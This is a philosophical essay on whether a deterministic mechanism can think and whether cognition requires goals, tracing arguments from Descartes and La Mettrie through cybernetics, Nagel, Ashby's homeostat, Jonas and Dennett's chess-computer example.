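# Whether a deterministic mechanism can be cognitive, and whether cognition requires goals

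## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a thing can think if its physical make-up accounts for every movement it makes. Some hold that such a thing cannot believe, intend or reason. Others hold that it can, but disagree about whether it must also pursue goals. René Descartes gave the dispute its modern form in *Discourse on the method* (1637), where he described animals as machines and reserved thought for human beings.

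Suppose an engineer has a robot vacuum cleaner's whole program, its wiring diagram and a log of every sensor reading. She can explain why it turned left: the bumper switch closed, the stored map marked a wall on the right, and for that combination the code reverses the left wheel. When the battery later ran low, the cleaner drove back to its dock. Someone watching might say that it noticed the chair leg, remembered where the dock was and wanted to recharge. The engineer and the observer can agree about every movement, past and future. The question is whether the observer's description is true alongside the engineer's or is only a convenient way of talking, and what would have to be the case for it to be true.

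Most people would deny that the cleaner thinks. But it is hard to give a reason that does not also apply to the person watching it, whose nerve cells presumably obey physical laws too.

### The terms

A mechanism, such as a mantle clock, is a system whose behaviour can be explained by its parts, their states and their interactions, without mentioning purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes a similar early definition by the philosopher Stuart Glennan, in which a mechanism is a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting according to direct causal laws. "Mechanism" is also the name of the thesis that organisms, including people, are systems of this kind.

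Determinism is the thesis that a system's present state and the laws governing it fix its next state. The vacuum cleaner is deterministic if its program uses no random source, because the same map, battery level and sensor readings then always produce the same wheel command. Being deterministic is different from being a mechanism, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A Geiger counter is a mechanism, but on the usual reading of quantum physics it isn't deterministic, because nothing fixes when an atom decays. An immaterial soul whose every thought followed by law from the previous one would be deterministic, but it would not be a mechanism because it would have no parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists determinism as one of several things that "mechanism" has meant over the centuries, including contact action and mathematisation.

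Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a thought can be about Superman even though he does not exist. Intentionality is broader than intending to act, since a person can think about a chair without planning to do anything with it. Cognition covers the processes by which a system perceives, learns, remembers, reasons or decides, as when a rat learns its way through a maze. Its exact boundary is part of the dispute, and researchers disagree even about whether bacteria are cognitive. Intelligence is the capacity to solve varied problems well. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but has little intelligence in this sense, because it can do almost nothing else. Only some definitions of intelligence include goals.

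Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards an end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes the observable marks of such behaviour that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel identified. One is plasticity, the ability to reach the end state from several starting points and by several routes. Another is persistence, the use of internal adjustments to stay on course despite disturbances. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom, but Nagel did not want to attribute a goal to it, so he added a condition to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. Any definition of goals in purely physical terms has to deal with cases like the marble.

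A function is what a part or state is supposed to do, and may fail to do. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a study of ends and functions in nature, gives the example of the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, whose function is to gauge the temperature. A corroded strip that no longer bends is malfunctioning, but a pebble that does not bend is not, because it never had that function. Okasha distinguishes functions from goals. We can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when behaviour has a goal, the goal can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with lamps can show, and that its function is to provide a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks escape from predators is the likelier benefit,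 but he accepts that goal and function can differ.

### Descartes's automata and La Mettrie's reply

In the fifth part of the *Discourse*, Descartes supposes that God has made a human body without a rational soul. He argues that its heart would still beat, and that this motion would follow from the arrangement of the heart's parts, its heat and the nature of the blood as necessarily as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. Light and sound would leave impressions in the brain, memory would keep them, and the limbs would move in ways suited to the objects around them, all without guidance from the will. He adds that this should not seem strange to people who have seen the moving figures that craftsmen build. He concludes that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell it from an ape.

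Descartes offers two tests that would expose a machine built to look like a human being. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out in pain when touched in a particular place, but it could never arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. Reason, he writes, is "an universal instrument", whereas organs need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements for every situation in life.

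Descartes then applies both tests to animals. He says magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. Some animals surpass us at particular tasks, but he counts this against their having minds, because they show no skill at all in other things. He compares them to a clock, which measures time more accurately than a person can.

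Descartes's argument for the flexibility test assumes that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. This was a fair description of clockwork, but it is false of a stored-program computer, in which the same parts carry out whatever procedure is in memory. The processor in the vacuum cleaner, for example, could play chess. Although this does not give the cleaner reason, it does mean that Descartes drew a conclusion about all machines from a limit of the machines he knew. His prediction that no machine would pass the language test has also proved wrong, since language models now reply aptly to most of what people type to them. Whether a machine that passes the test thinks is a separate question, which Descartes did not need to settle because he expected no machine to pass.

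Julien Offray de La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine* (1748), accepted the account of animals as machines and extended it to people. He was a physician, and much of his evidence was medical: fever, opium, hunger, coffee and old age all change a person's thoughts by changing the body. He argued from anatomy too, saying that the human brain resembles the brains of quadrupeds and differs mainly in being larger and more convoluted. He compared a man to Huygens's planetary clock and an ape to an ordinary watch, which has fewer wheels and springs. He disputed the claim that only people can have language, and proposed sending an ape to Amman, a teacher famous for training deaf pupils to speak. He also thought that Vaucanson, who had built a mechanical flute player and duck, would have needed only greater skill to build a talking man, "a mechanism no longer to be regarded as impossible".

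Descartes and La Mettrie meant different things by "machine". A reference article from EBSCO recounts that La Mettrie at first objected to Descartes calling animals machines, because it implied that they neither think nor feel. Three years later he adopted the word without changing his view, and described both animals and humans as machines that feel. In his view, being a machine is as compatible with having thoughts as being an ape is with feeling pleasure.

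La Mettrie's evidence shows that thought depends on the body, which is less than he wanted to prove. Descartes held that the soul is joined to the body more closely than a pilot to a ship, so he too could expect opium to cloud the mind. La Mettrie also admits that he does not know how matter comes to feel, and says he is content not to know. He is even more cautious about purposes. He presents the old Epicurean suggestion that the eye was not made for seeing and sees only because it happens to have the form and place it has, but he does not take a side.

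### Determined, built of mindless parts, or rigid

Someone who calls the vacuum cleaner "only a machine" may mean different things. One is that it could not have done otherwise, because its state when the bumper closed allowed only one wheel command. This is a weaker reason than it seems for denying that a thing thinks. A woman who is good at arithmetic is more or less bound to answer twelve when asked for seven plus five. If her state had left it open whether she would say eleven, she would be worse at arithmetic without being any more of a thinker. The complaint is a stronger objection to saying that the machine chooses freely or is morally responsible, but those are separate questions.

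Another objection is that no part of the cleaner has a mind, since no switch, wheel or line of code perceives the chair. That is true, but as far as anyone knows it is also true of single nerve cells. Mindless parts imply a mindless whole only if thinking is a property that a whole has only by adding up what its parts have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The sandpile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. The clock's abilities depend on how its parts fit together and on the timing of their movements, and it keeps time although none of its wheels does so alone. The example does not prove that thinking also comes from organisation, but it removes the presumption that it could not.

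Descartes's flexibility test rests on the objection that machines are rigid. A robot cleaner, for example, has a routine for chair legs but none for spilt milk, which it spreads over the floor. This objection concerns what a particular machine can do, so it applies to some machines more than others, and better engineering can partly meet it. Rigidity does not follow from determinism. A chess program with no random element can handle positions that nobody foresaw, and a slot machine driven by radioactive decay would be as rigid as an ordinary one, even though its results would be undetermined.

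Adding chance to the cleaner would not make it a better candidate for cognition. Suppose the engineer wires a Geiger counter to it, so that after each bump it turns left if the counter clicks within a second and right if it does not. The cleaner is no longer deterministic, and she can no longer predict its turns, but its parts are as mindless as before and it still spreads the milk. Anyone who denied that it chose its direction when the program determined the turn is unlikely to grant that it chooses now that radioactive decay does. Such a critic wanted the cleaner to choose for reasons of its own, and chance does not supply reasons. This is why the dispute about minds changed little when physics gave up strict determinism in the twentieth century. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher whose work recurs in this debate, began an essay on responsibility with a remark that *Tropism and Equivocation*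 quotes, "mechanism is here to stay, unlike determinism and its denial".

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Much of the disagreement comes down to three claims. Each has able defenders, and together they are inconsistent.

1. Whatever is cognitive is goal-directed.
2. If a deterministic mechanism fully explains what a system does, that system is not goal-directed.
3. Some systems whose behaviour a deterministic mechanism fully explains are cognitive.

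The three claims cannot all be true. The third implies that some system *s* is cognitive and that a deterministic mechanism fully explains its behaviour. The first then implies that *s* is goal-directed, because it is cognitive, and the second implies that it is not, because a deterministic mechanism explains its behaviour. If C stands for "is cognitive", G for "is goal-directed" and M for "has a full explanation as a deterministic mechanism", the claims are ∀x(Cx → Gx), ∀x(Mx → ¬Gx) and ∃x(Mx ∧ Cx). The first two entail ∀x(Mx → ¬Cx), which is the denial of the third. Any two of the claims can be true together, so giving up one is enough to remove the contradiction. The contradiction remains if the word "deterministic" is deleted throughout.

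In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm denies that any deterministic mechanism is cognitive, because he thinks a complete neural explanation of behaviour rules out desires and intentions as causes. Descartes also denies that such a mechanism can reason, but on different grounds, since neither of his tests involves goals.

Others deny that mechanism excludes goals. The idea that it does is appealing partly because explaining an action by its goal seems to make a future event the cause of a present one. Okasha reports that the biologist Ernst Mayr answered this worry by arguing that, in organisms, an evolved program already encodes the end state before the process begins, so ordinary causes suffice. Nagel went further and held that being goal-directed is just a matter of how a system's parts are organised. Tugby rejects that reduction. He treats goals as real features of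 the world, many of them based in the causal powers of things, and he is willing to count a thermostat as goal-directed. On his view, an explanation that never mentions goals would be incomplete.

Hutto, in *The Reign of Prince Auto*, reaches a similar result by asking what explanations are for. One of two hunters asks why a bird is doing what it is doing, and the other replies that processes in its brain are working the muscles of its wings. The reply may be correct, but it does not answer the question, which called for a purposive explanation, one that says what the behaviour was for. If the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, a complete mechanical explanation does not undermine the purposive one. Malcolm's argument is directed against the claim that the two are compatible in this way, so the hunters' exchange alone cannot settle the matter.

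The ordinary notion of intentionality gives some reason to doubt that cognition requires goals, since a thought can be about a chair without serving any aim that concerns chairs. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela rejected the requirement outright. They described living things as machines without purposes but still counted them as cognitive.

Some philosophers do not fit this scheme because they doubt that there is a plain fact for the claims to be about. Dennett proposed that we predict many systems best by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. On his view, a system has those beliefs if the stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He can therefore accept a complete mechanical account of the vacuum cleaner and still ask how much the watcher's description helps to predict what it does. Okasha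 considers a more sceptical view of goals in biology, that people project them onto nature. Some who hold this view would remove talk of goals from science, and others would keep it as an aid to discovery that is not literally true. Kant had already held that we must judge organisms as if they were purposes, without claiming to know that they are. The view that goals are projected is awkward for anyone who also thinks that cognition requires goals, because whether an animal thinks would then depend partly on how observers find it useful to describe the animal.

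Others accept that some mechanisms think but deny that perfect behavior is enough to show that a mechanism does. They think the kind of mechanism matters, but disagree about which kind is required. Some look to how the system processes information, some to a history of selection or learning, and some to whether it keeps itself alive. On these views, two machines could respond identically in every situation while only one of them was thinking. A critic who denies on such grounds that the vacuum cleaner thinks must explain what it lacks. One of the most common answers is "goals of its own", although the cleaner does return to its dock from any corner of the room and steer around obstacles.

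## A homing torpedo and the claim that feedback is purpose

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed, but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then applied this idea to machines, animals and people. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that some machines have purposes, and gave as an example a torpedo that steers itself towards its target. Engineers can explain every turn of such a torpedo's rudder, so if it really has a purpose, a system with a complete mechanical explanation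 can be goal-directed.

### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object from the outside. They define its input as any outside event that changes it, its output as any change it makes in its surroundings, and its behaviour as any change in its relation to those surroundings. They leave out the object's materials and the arrangement of its parts so that the same terms apply to a cat and a machine. They then divide behaviour into classes, step by step.

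Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, as a torpedo does with its own motor. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The torpedo's goal would be contact with a ship's hull.

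Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify the behaviour as it happens. A frog's strike at a fly does not involve feedback, because the strike is probably over before a nerve signal could pass from the eye through the brain to the muscles. The torpedo keeps correcting its course until it hits. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, whereas philosophers had long used the word for any explanation in terms of ends.

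Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object responds to where its goal will be. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. The cat's prediction is first-order because it extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to allow for the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make higher-order predictions.

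The phrase "may be interpreted" looks like a weakness, since someone could interpret almost anything as directed at a goal. The three men admit that it is vague, and defend the notion of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. A woman who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. This is plausible for the woman, who knows what she has decided to do. A torpedo can't report any decision, so the case for its having a purpose rests on how closely its behaviour resembles hers.

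### Why the clock and the gun fail

Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's orderly movement does not head for any final condition, since the hands pass twelve and carry on. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it works the same way when fired at random.

If a ship turns after the shot, a bullet carries on to where the gunner aimed, but a target-seeking torpedo changes course because its movement depends on the target's position. The paper uses the engineers' term "servomechanism" for machines whose purposeful behaviour is intrinsic in this way.

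"Intrinsic" also has an older and more demanding meaning. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the system itself, whereas an assigned, or extrinsic, purpose comes from a designer, user or observer. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant, who used it to separate living things from artefacts. A knife is for cutting because someone made it or uses it for that, but a plant grows and maintains itself by its own activity. The 1943 paper groups the torpedo with the plant, and much of the later criticism is about whether it belongs there.

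### A feedback loop in numbers

*The Engineering of Purpose* explains negative feedback with a toilet cistern. As the water rises, it lifts a float, which closes the valve that let the water in. If the level falls, the float drops and reopens the valve.

A torpedo's steering can work on the same principle. Suppose that microphones in its nose measure the angle *e*, in degrees, between its heading and the noise of a ship, counted as positive when the ship is to the right. Once a second the rudder turns the torpedo towards the noise by *k* times that angle. If the ship's bearing stays the same, the error one second later is

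*e*(next) = *e* − *k* × *e* = (1 − *k*) × *e*.

The number *k* is the gain, or the strength of the correction. Starting 20 degrees off course, three torpedoes with different gains would have these errors:

| Seconds | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −67.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 101.25 |

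With a gain of 0.5, the torpedo turns smoothly towards the ship. With 1.5, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. With 2.5, each correction creates a larger error than it removes, and after four seconds the torpedo is heading away from the ship. The error shrinks only if the gain *k* is between 0 and 2.

Delay makes this worse. If the rudder responds to a reading one second old, the rule becomes *e*(next) = *e* − *k* × *e*(previous). With a gain of 1.5, which was harmless without the delay, a torpedo that has been 20 degrees off course then has errors of −10, −40, −25, 35 and 72.5 degrees. After the first second it has swung past the ship, but the rudder is still responding to the old reading and keeps turning it the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that feedback without enough damping can become positive at some frequencies of oscillation, so that it adds to the error.

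They compare this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but if a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The disorder is called purpose tremor, and *The Things We Do* points out that the word "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's later book *Cybernetics* only in connection with this disorder.

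The comparison is good evidence that reaching for things depends on feedback, but weaker evidence that purpose consists of feedback. The patient still intends to drink, and knows he does, while the feedback loop that should guide his hand is failing. If his purpose were the proper working of that loop, he would no longer have that purpose. A defender of the claim could reply that his purpose consists of some other feedback loop, which makes him try again or ask for a straw. That may be true, but the patient's tremor doesn't show that his purpose consists of such a loop.

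### Teleology and determinism

Each error in the table depends only on the gain and the previous error. The eventual collision plays no part in the calculation, so the torpedo does not need a future event to cause a present one. *The Engineering of Purpose* calls this process circular causation, in which present causes have present effects that feed back to those causes.

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, teleology in their sense "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". A bullet and a homing torpedo can both be deterministic, but only the torpedo is teleological, because only its behaviour depends on the remaining error. This is correct as far as it goes. The first reading and the gain determine every later number in the table, yet the process still corrects the error.

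Their account of purpose without feedback is less consistent. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The frog fits this, since it must see the fly before it strikes. But they also mention a machine that cannot sense light, which someone has set to hit a shining object. No signal from the object reaches the machine. Only the person who aimed it saw the light, so if its behaviour has a purpose, that person assigned it.

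### Taylor's objections and the reply

In 1950, *Philosophy of Science*, which had published the original paper, printed a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor and a reply to it in the same issue. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) criticises the original paper's definitions. He argues that if behaviour is any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever something moves near it. He also notes that the original paper never defines "correlation", and he takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

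The first point is weak, because a boulder in a stream supplies no energy and so its behaviour is passive. The second is more serious, because almost anything that comes to a stop then has some definite relation to something else. A clock whose spring runs down at midnight has reached a final condition correlated with the hour. We don't call that condition its goal, because we already know what people want clocks for. Taylor thought the problem was general, and that it was hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes.

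In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener reply to Taylor, who they say seems to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

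Suppose a driver is chasing a pedestrian to return a lost wallet and means to brake at the last moment. Until he brakes, his car could follow exactly the same path as if he meant to kill the pedestrian. His purpose depends on what he wants and what he believes his driving will achieve. Taylor later gave this kind of account of purpose. An observer who records only the car's movements up to that point may guess the driver's purpose, but can't determine it from those movements alone.

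Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that Taylor and other critics mainly attacked the treatment of the system as a black box and the use of the word "teleological", and largely accepted the notion of feedback itself. A defender can therefore drop the black-box method and hold that a torpedo's purpose is a fact about its internal feedback loop, which an engineer can discover by opening the torpedo. This position is better than the 1943 paper's, but its defender still has to explain how the loop determines what the goal is.

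### Absent goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler, in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), raised two problems for the claim that feedback is purpose. One is that the goal may not exist. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Since no mouse is there, none can send the cat signals, and the cat cannot reach a definite correlation with one. Okasha gives a similar example of a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. People pursue nonexistent goals in more elaborate ways, as when explorers searched for Eldorado.

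A defender might reply that the cat is directed at a mouse because it would pounce if one appeared. But it might also pounce on a ball of wool, and we would not say it was waiting for wool. This raises Scheffler's other problem, that several goals can fit the same behaviour. A torpedo closing in on a merchant ship also closes in on the propeller, the cargo and the captain. It ends up in a definite spatial relation to all of them, and reducing the error for one reduces it for the others.

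Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. If the navy plays propeller noise from a buoy half a mile from the ship and the torpedo heads for the buoy, then it was not following the ship as such, or the captain. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* treats organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. This suggests that the torpedo's goal is to keep the signals from its two microphones equal. That deals with both of Scheffler's problems, because the signals exist even when the ship does not, and engineers can disturb the signals to test whether the loop controls them.

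The disadvantage is that the goal is no longer the ship. A torpedo that blows up a buoy has achieved everything its loop controls, but the submarine's crew would say it missed. To agree with them, we have to mention what the torpedo is for. A person who looks for Eldorado and finds a village with some gold, however, knows without a designer's help that this is not what he was looking for.

Okasha thinks that a system's behaviour is compatible with many different goals, and that it is better to look for the goal inside the system. He finds it most promising to identify an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. In some animals, the system compares the represented state with its actual state and then changes its actual state. Mayr appealed instead to an evolved program, and thought that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. Either proposal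 can explain how a system could pursue something that is absent, since an inner state, like a map, can represent something that does not exist. But each must then explain what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another.

### Nagel's repair and the pendulum

Nagel required plasticity and persistence, and to exclude things like the marble in its bowl, he added that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum is a good test of this condition because it returns to its lowest point from either side, even after a gust of wind, but nobody thinks it has a goal.

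In a simple pendulum, the bob's displacement fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary separately. For a bob of mass *m* at an angle θ from the vertical, the force along its arc is *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Nagel contrasted the pendulum with James Watt's governor for steam engines. Two metal balls on hinged arms spin with the engine and move outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam and slows the engine. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two without the connection an engineer has built.

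In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of this requirement on pendulums. If the system only needs two independent variables, a bob on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on the bob and temperature changes the length of the band. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes a system that everyone in the debate counts as goal-directed, the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water content of the blood. The kidneys and muscles both respond to the blood, but not directly to each other.

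Nagel's later version allows disturbance and correction to be in balance if the system itself produces the balance, as the governor does. Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl also meets this condition. The marble would not return to the middle if the bowl were shattered, so the balance depends on the system's structure as well as on the law of gravity.

The 1943 paper offers a partial answer. A marble and a pendulum are passive, because the energy that brings them back came from the push that displaced them. In the governor, a small movement of the balls controls a much larger flow of energy from the boiler. So we might say that a goal-directed system has its own energy supply and releases that energy according to the size of the error. This definition excludes the marble, the rubber pendulum and the magnetic pendulum, but it seems to include the Sun. If fusion in the Sun's core speeds up,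 the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The Sun supplies its own energy and negative feedback keeps its core close to 15 million degrees, but hardly anyone would call this its goal. We could exclude the Sun by requiring a separate part whose function is to measure the error, but Nagel wanted to define goals without relying on concepts like function.

Bedau thinks that value is at least part of what is missing. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is something like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls just as it would on a table, but its rolling now contributes to a goal, because balance is good for the creature. A governor likewise benefits the people who use the engine. Benefit alone is not enough, since the Sun's steadiness benefits nearly everything alive on Earth. Bedau says only that value must play the right role. A natural suggestion is that the benefit must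 help explain why the behaviour occurs, which is how later philosophers understood functions acquired by selection.

### Ashby's homeostat

A torpedo or governor works only if an engineer has chosen a suitable gain beforehand. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could find suitable settings for itself, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each magnet's position controlled the electric current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents the unit received moved its magnet. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets settled or swung to their extremes.

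Ashby's magnets stood for what he called essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits if an animal is to survive. When a magnet went outside its limits, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, changing how the unit responded to incoming currents. Ashby took the values of these settings from a table of random numbers, so the switch did not select a new one to suit the disturbance. If the magnet stayed out of range, the switch moved again. Four units with 25 settings each have 390,625 combinations, and the search stopped at any combination that kept all the magnets within their limits.

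We can add the same device to the torpedo with a gain of 2.5, whose errors were 20, −30, 45 and −67.5 degrees. Suppose that a switch moves to the next gain on its list whenever the error exceeds 60 degrees in either direction, and that the next gain happens to be 0.5. The next errors are then about −34, −17 and −8 degrees, and the switch stays where it is. If the new gain had failed to bring the error within 60 degrees, the switch would have moved again.

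Ashby could reverse a connection in the homeostat by hand, so that it pushed the magnets the wrong way instead of correcting them. The magnets would swing out of range, the switches would step through their settings, and the machine would settle into a different arrangement that worked with the reversed connection. The homeostat is still deterministic, because Ashby wired in the random values before he turned it on. The state of its magnets, currents and switches fixes what it will do next unless something disturbs it from outside. Descartes had assumed that a machine needs a ready arrangement of parts for each situation it can handle. The homeostat has a stock of arrangements, but no one matched them to situations in advance.

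This goes beyond the torpedo, but only to a limited extent. The homeostat searches blindly and keeps no record of which settings worked before. At one trial a second, it would need about four and a half days to go through every combination, and a machine with ten such units would need about three million years. The homeostat finds its own way of keeping its magnets near the centre, but Ashby built in the requirement that they stay there and chose the limits.

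### Jonas on serving an end and having one

Hans Jonas, in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), objected that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of a crew who want to sink a ship, but it has no purpose of its own. It has something like sense organs and muscles, but Jonas thought that in an animal a third element, need, connects sensing to movement. The animal feels this need as hunger or fear, and a torpedo has nothing like it. Jonas traced the difference to metabolism. A machine still exists when switched off, but an animal has to keep exchanging material with its surroundings to exist.

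Drawing on the critics of cybernetics, Nahas similarly argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that artefacts have purposes only because they contribute to agents' goals. If so, we cannot use a torpedo's purpose to explain what it is for an animal to have a purpose, because the explanation would already rely on the purposes of the people who made the torpedo.

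A defender can answer that the source of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is. If the crew realise after firing that the ship is friendly, they will want the torpedo to miss, but it will keep turning towards the ship, so what they now want doesn't explain its course. People also get many of their goals from parents, evolution and advertising, and we still count those goals as their own. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the fact that machines have designers. It is less effective against Jonas, who can agree that the torpedo's loop explains its course and still point out that nothing can go well or badly for the torpedo, even when hitting a friendly ship is a disaster for both crews.

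Another answer is to build a machine with needs. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but this is not much like hunger, because the cleaner can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and then work as well as before. An engineer might instead build a machine that would fall apart unless it kept finding energy and materials to repair itself. The contrast between a torpedo and an animal does not show that such a machine is impossible or that it could not be deterministic. Some later theorists tried to explain intrinsic purpose in terms of this kind of self-production.

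Jonas's distinction also matters for the argument that mechanism excludes goals, because it separates two meanings of "goal-directed". If a system is goal-directed whenever negative feedback controls its behaviour, the torpedo shows that a deterministic mechanism can be goal-directed. But then there is little reason to think that everything cognitive is goal-directed, since a man daydreaming in the bath need not be correcting any error. It is more plausible that thinkers must have goals if goals are ends that matter to the system itself, but the torpedo doesn't show that a mechanism can have goals of that kind. Neither the torpedo nor the homeostat has anything at stake, so a defender would need an example of a deterministic machine that does.

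## A chess computer and attributed beliefs

The argument about the torpedo mostly concerned what a machine must contain, or have at stake, before it can have a purpose. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began instead with the person trying to predict the machine. He asked when it is useful to explain a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and his main example was a chess-playing computer.

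### One move, three predictions

Suppose a deterministic chess program is playing White. Its rook is on e1 with an empty file in front of it. Black's king is on g8, behind three of its own pawns, and no black piece can defend the back row. Moving the rook to e8 is checkmate. Three people try to predict the program's move.

An engineer who knew the charge on every transistor could work out from the laws of physics which letters would appear on the screen. Dennett calls this method of prediction the physical stance. He thought the calculation would be pointless and enormous, but possible in principle. He added that any quantum randomness in the parts would cancel out unless someone had built in a device to amplify it.

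A programmer could read the code instead. Suppose the code lists every legal move, scores the position each would lead to, with checkmate highest, and plays the move with the best score. She can predict rook to e8 without knowing what the computer is made of. This is the design stance, which assumes each part will do what it is for. We take it whenever we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin.

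The program's opponent may not have seen its circuits or code. He reasons that the program is trying to win and has the position of every piece, so it will play the winning move. In this approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, the predictor asks what it would be most rational to do, given certain goals, the rules and the available information. By "rational" Dennett means only that the system's design is the best one for reaching its goals. He thinks it is a small step to call the goals desires and the information beliefs.

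All three people predict the same move, but their methods fail in different circumstances. If a cracked solder joint is about to make the machine freeze, only the engineer can foresee it. If a coding error stops rooks from moving more than six squares, the winning seven-square move never gets onto the list. The programmer can discover this by reading the code, while the opponent wrongly expects checkmate. But the opponent's method is by far the quickest, and Dennett observed that the best programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in any other way.

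In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask whether the chess computer really had beliefs. He had claimed only that people could predict its moves by attributing beliefs to it, which he called taking the intentional stance. The predictions are the same if people prefer to speak of "belief-analogues". Dennett wrote that a player could refuse to take this stance, but would then lose to the computer. The method works whether or not the machine is deterministic.

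This makes the intentional description compatible with a complete mechanical one, but only because it claims very little. If calling the program a believer just means that the description is useful, people who deny that mechanisms can think have no reason to object. Malcolm could have played against the computer in the same way. The description can show that a mechanism is cognitive only if it is true as well as useful.

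### The program that brought its queen out early

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes Dennett's story about a designer of chess programs who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from processes the programmer had written for other reasons.

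Cummins explains how a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the programmer designed the scoring with the later stages of the game in mind, it might favour aggressive moves. Few of these are available in the opening, so the program would find no other move that scored well enough and would turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, strong opponents might attack the program's knights so that only the queen could protect them. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out would then be the opponent's goal.

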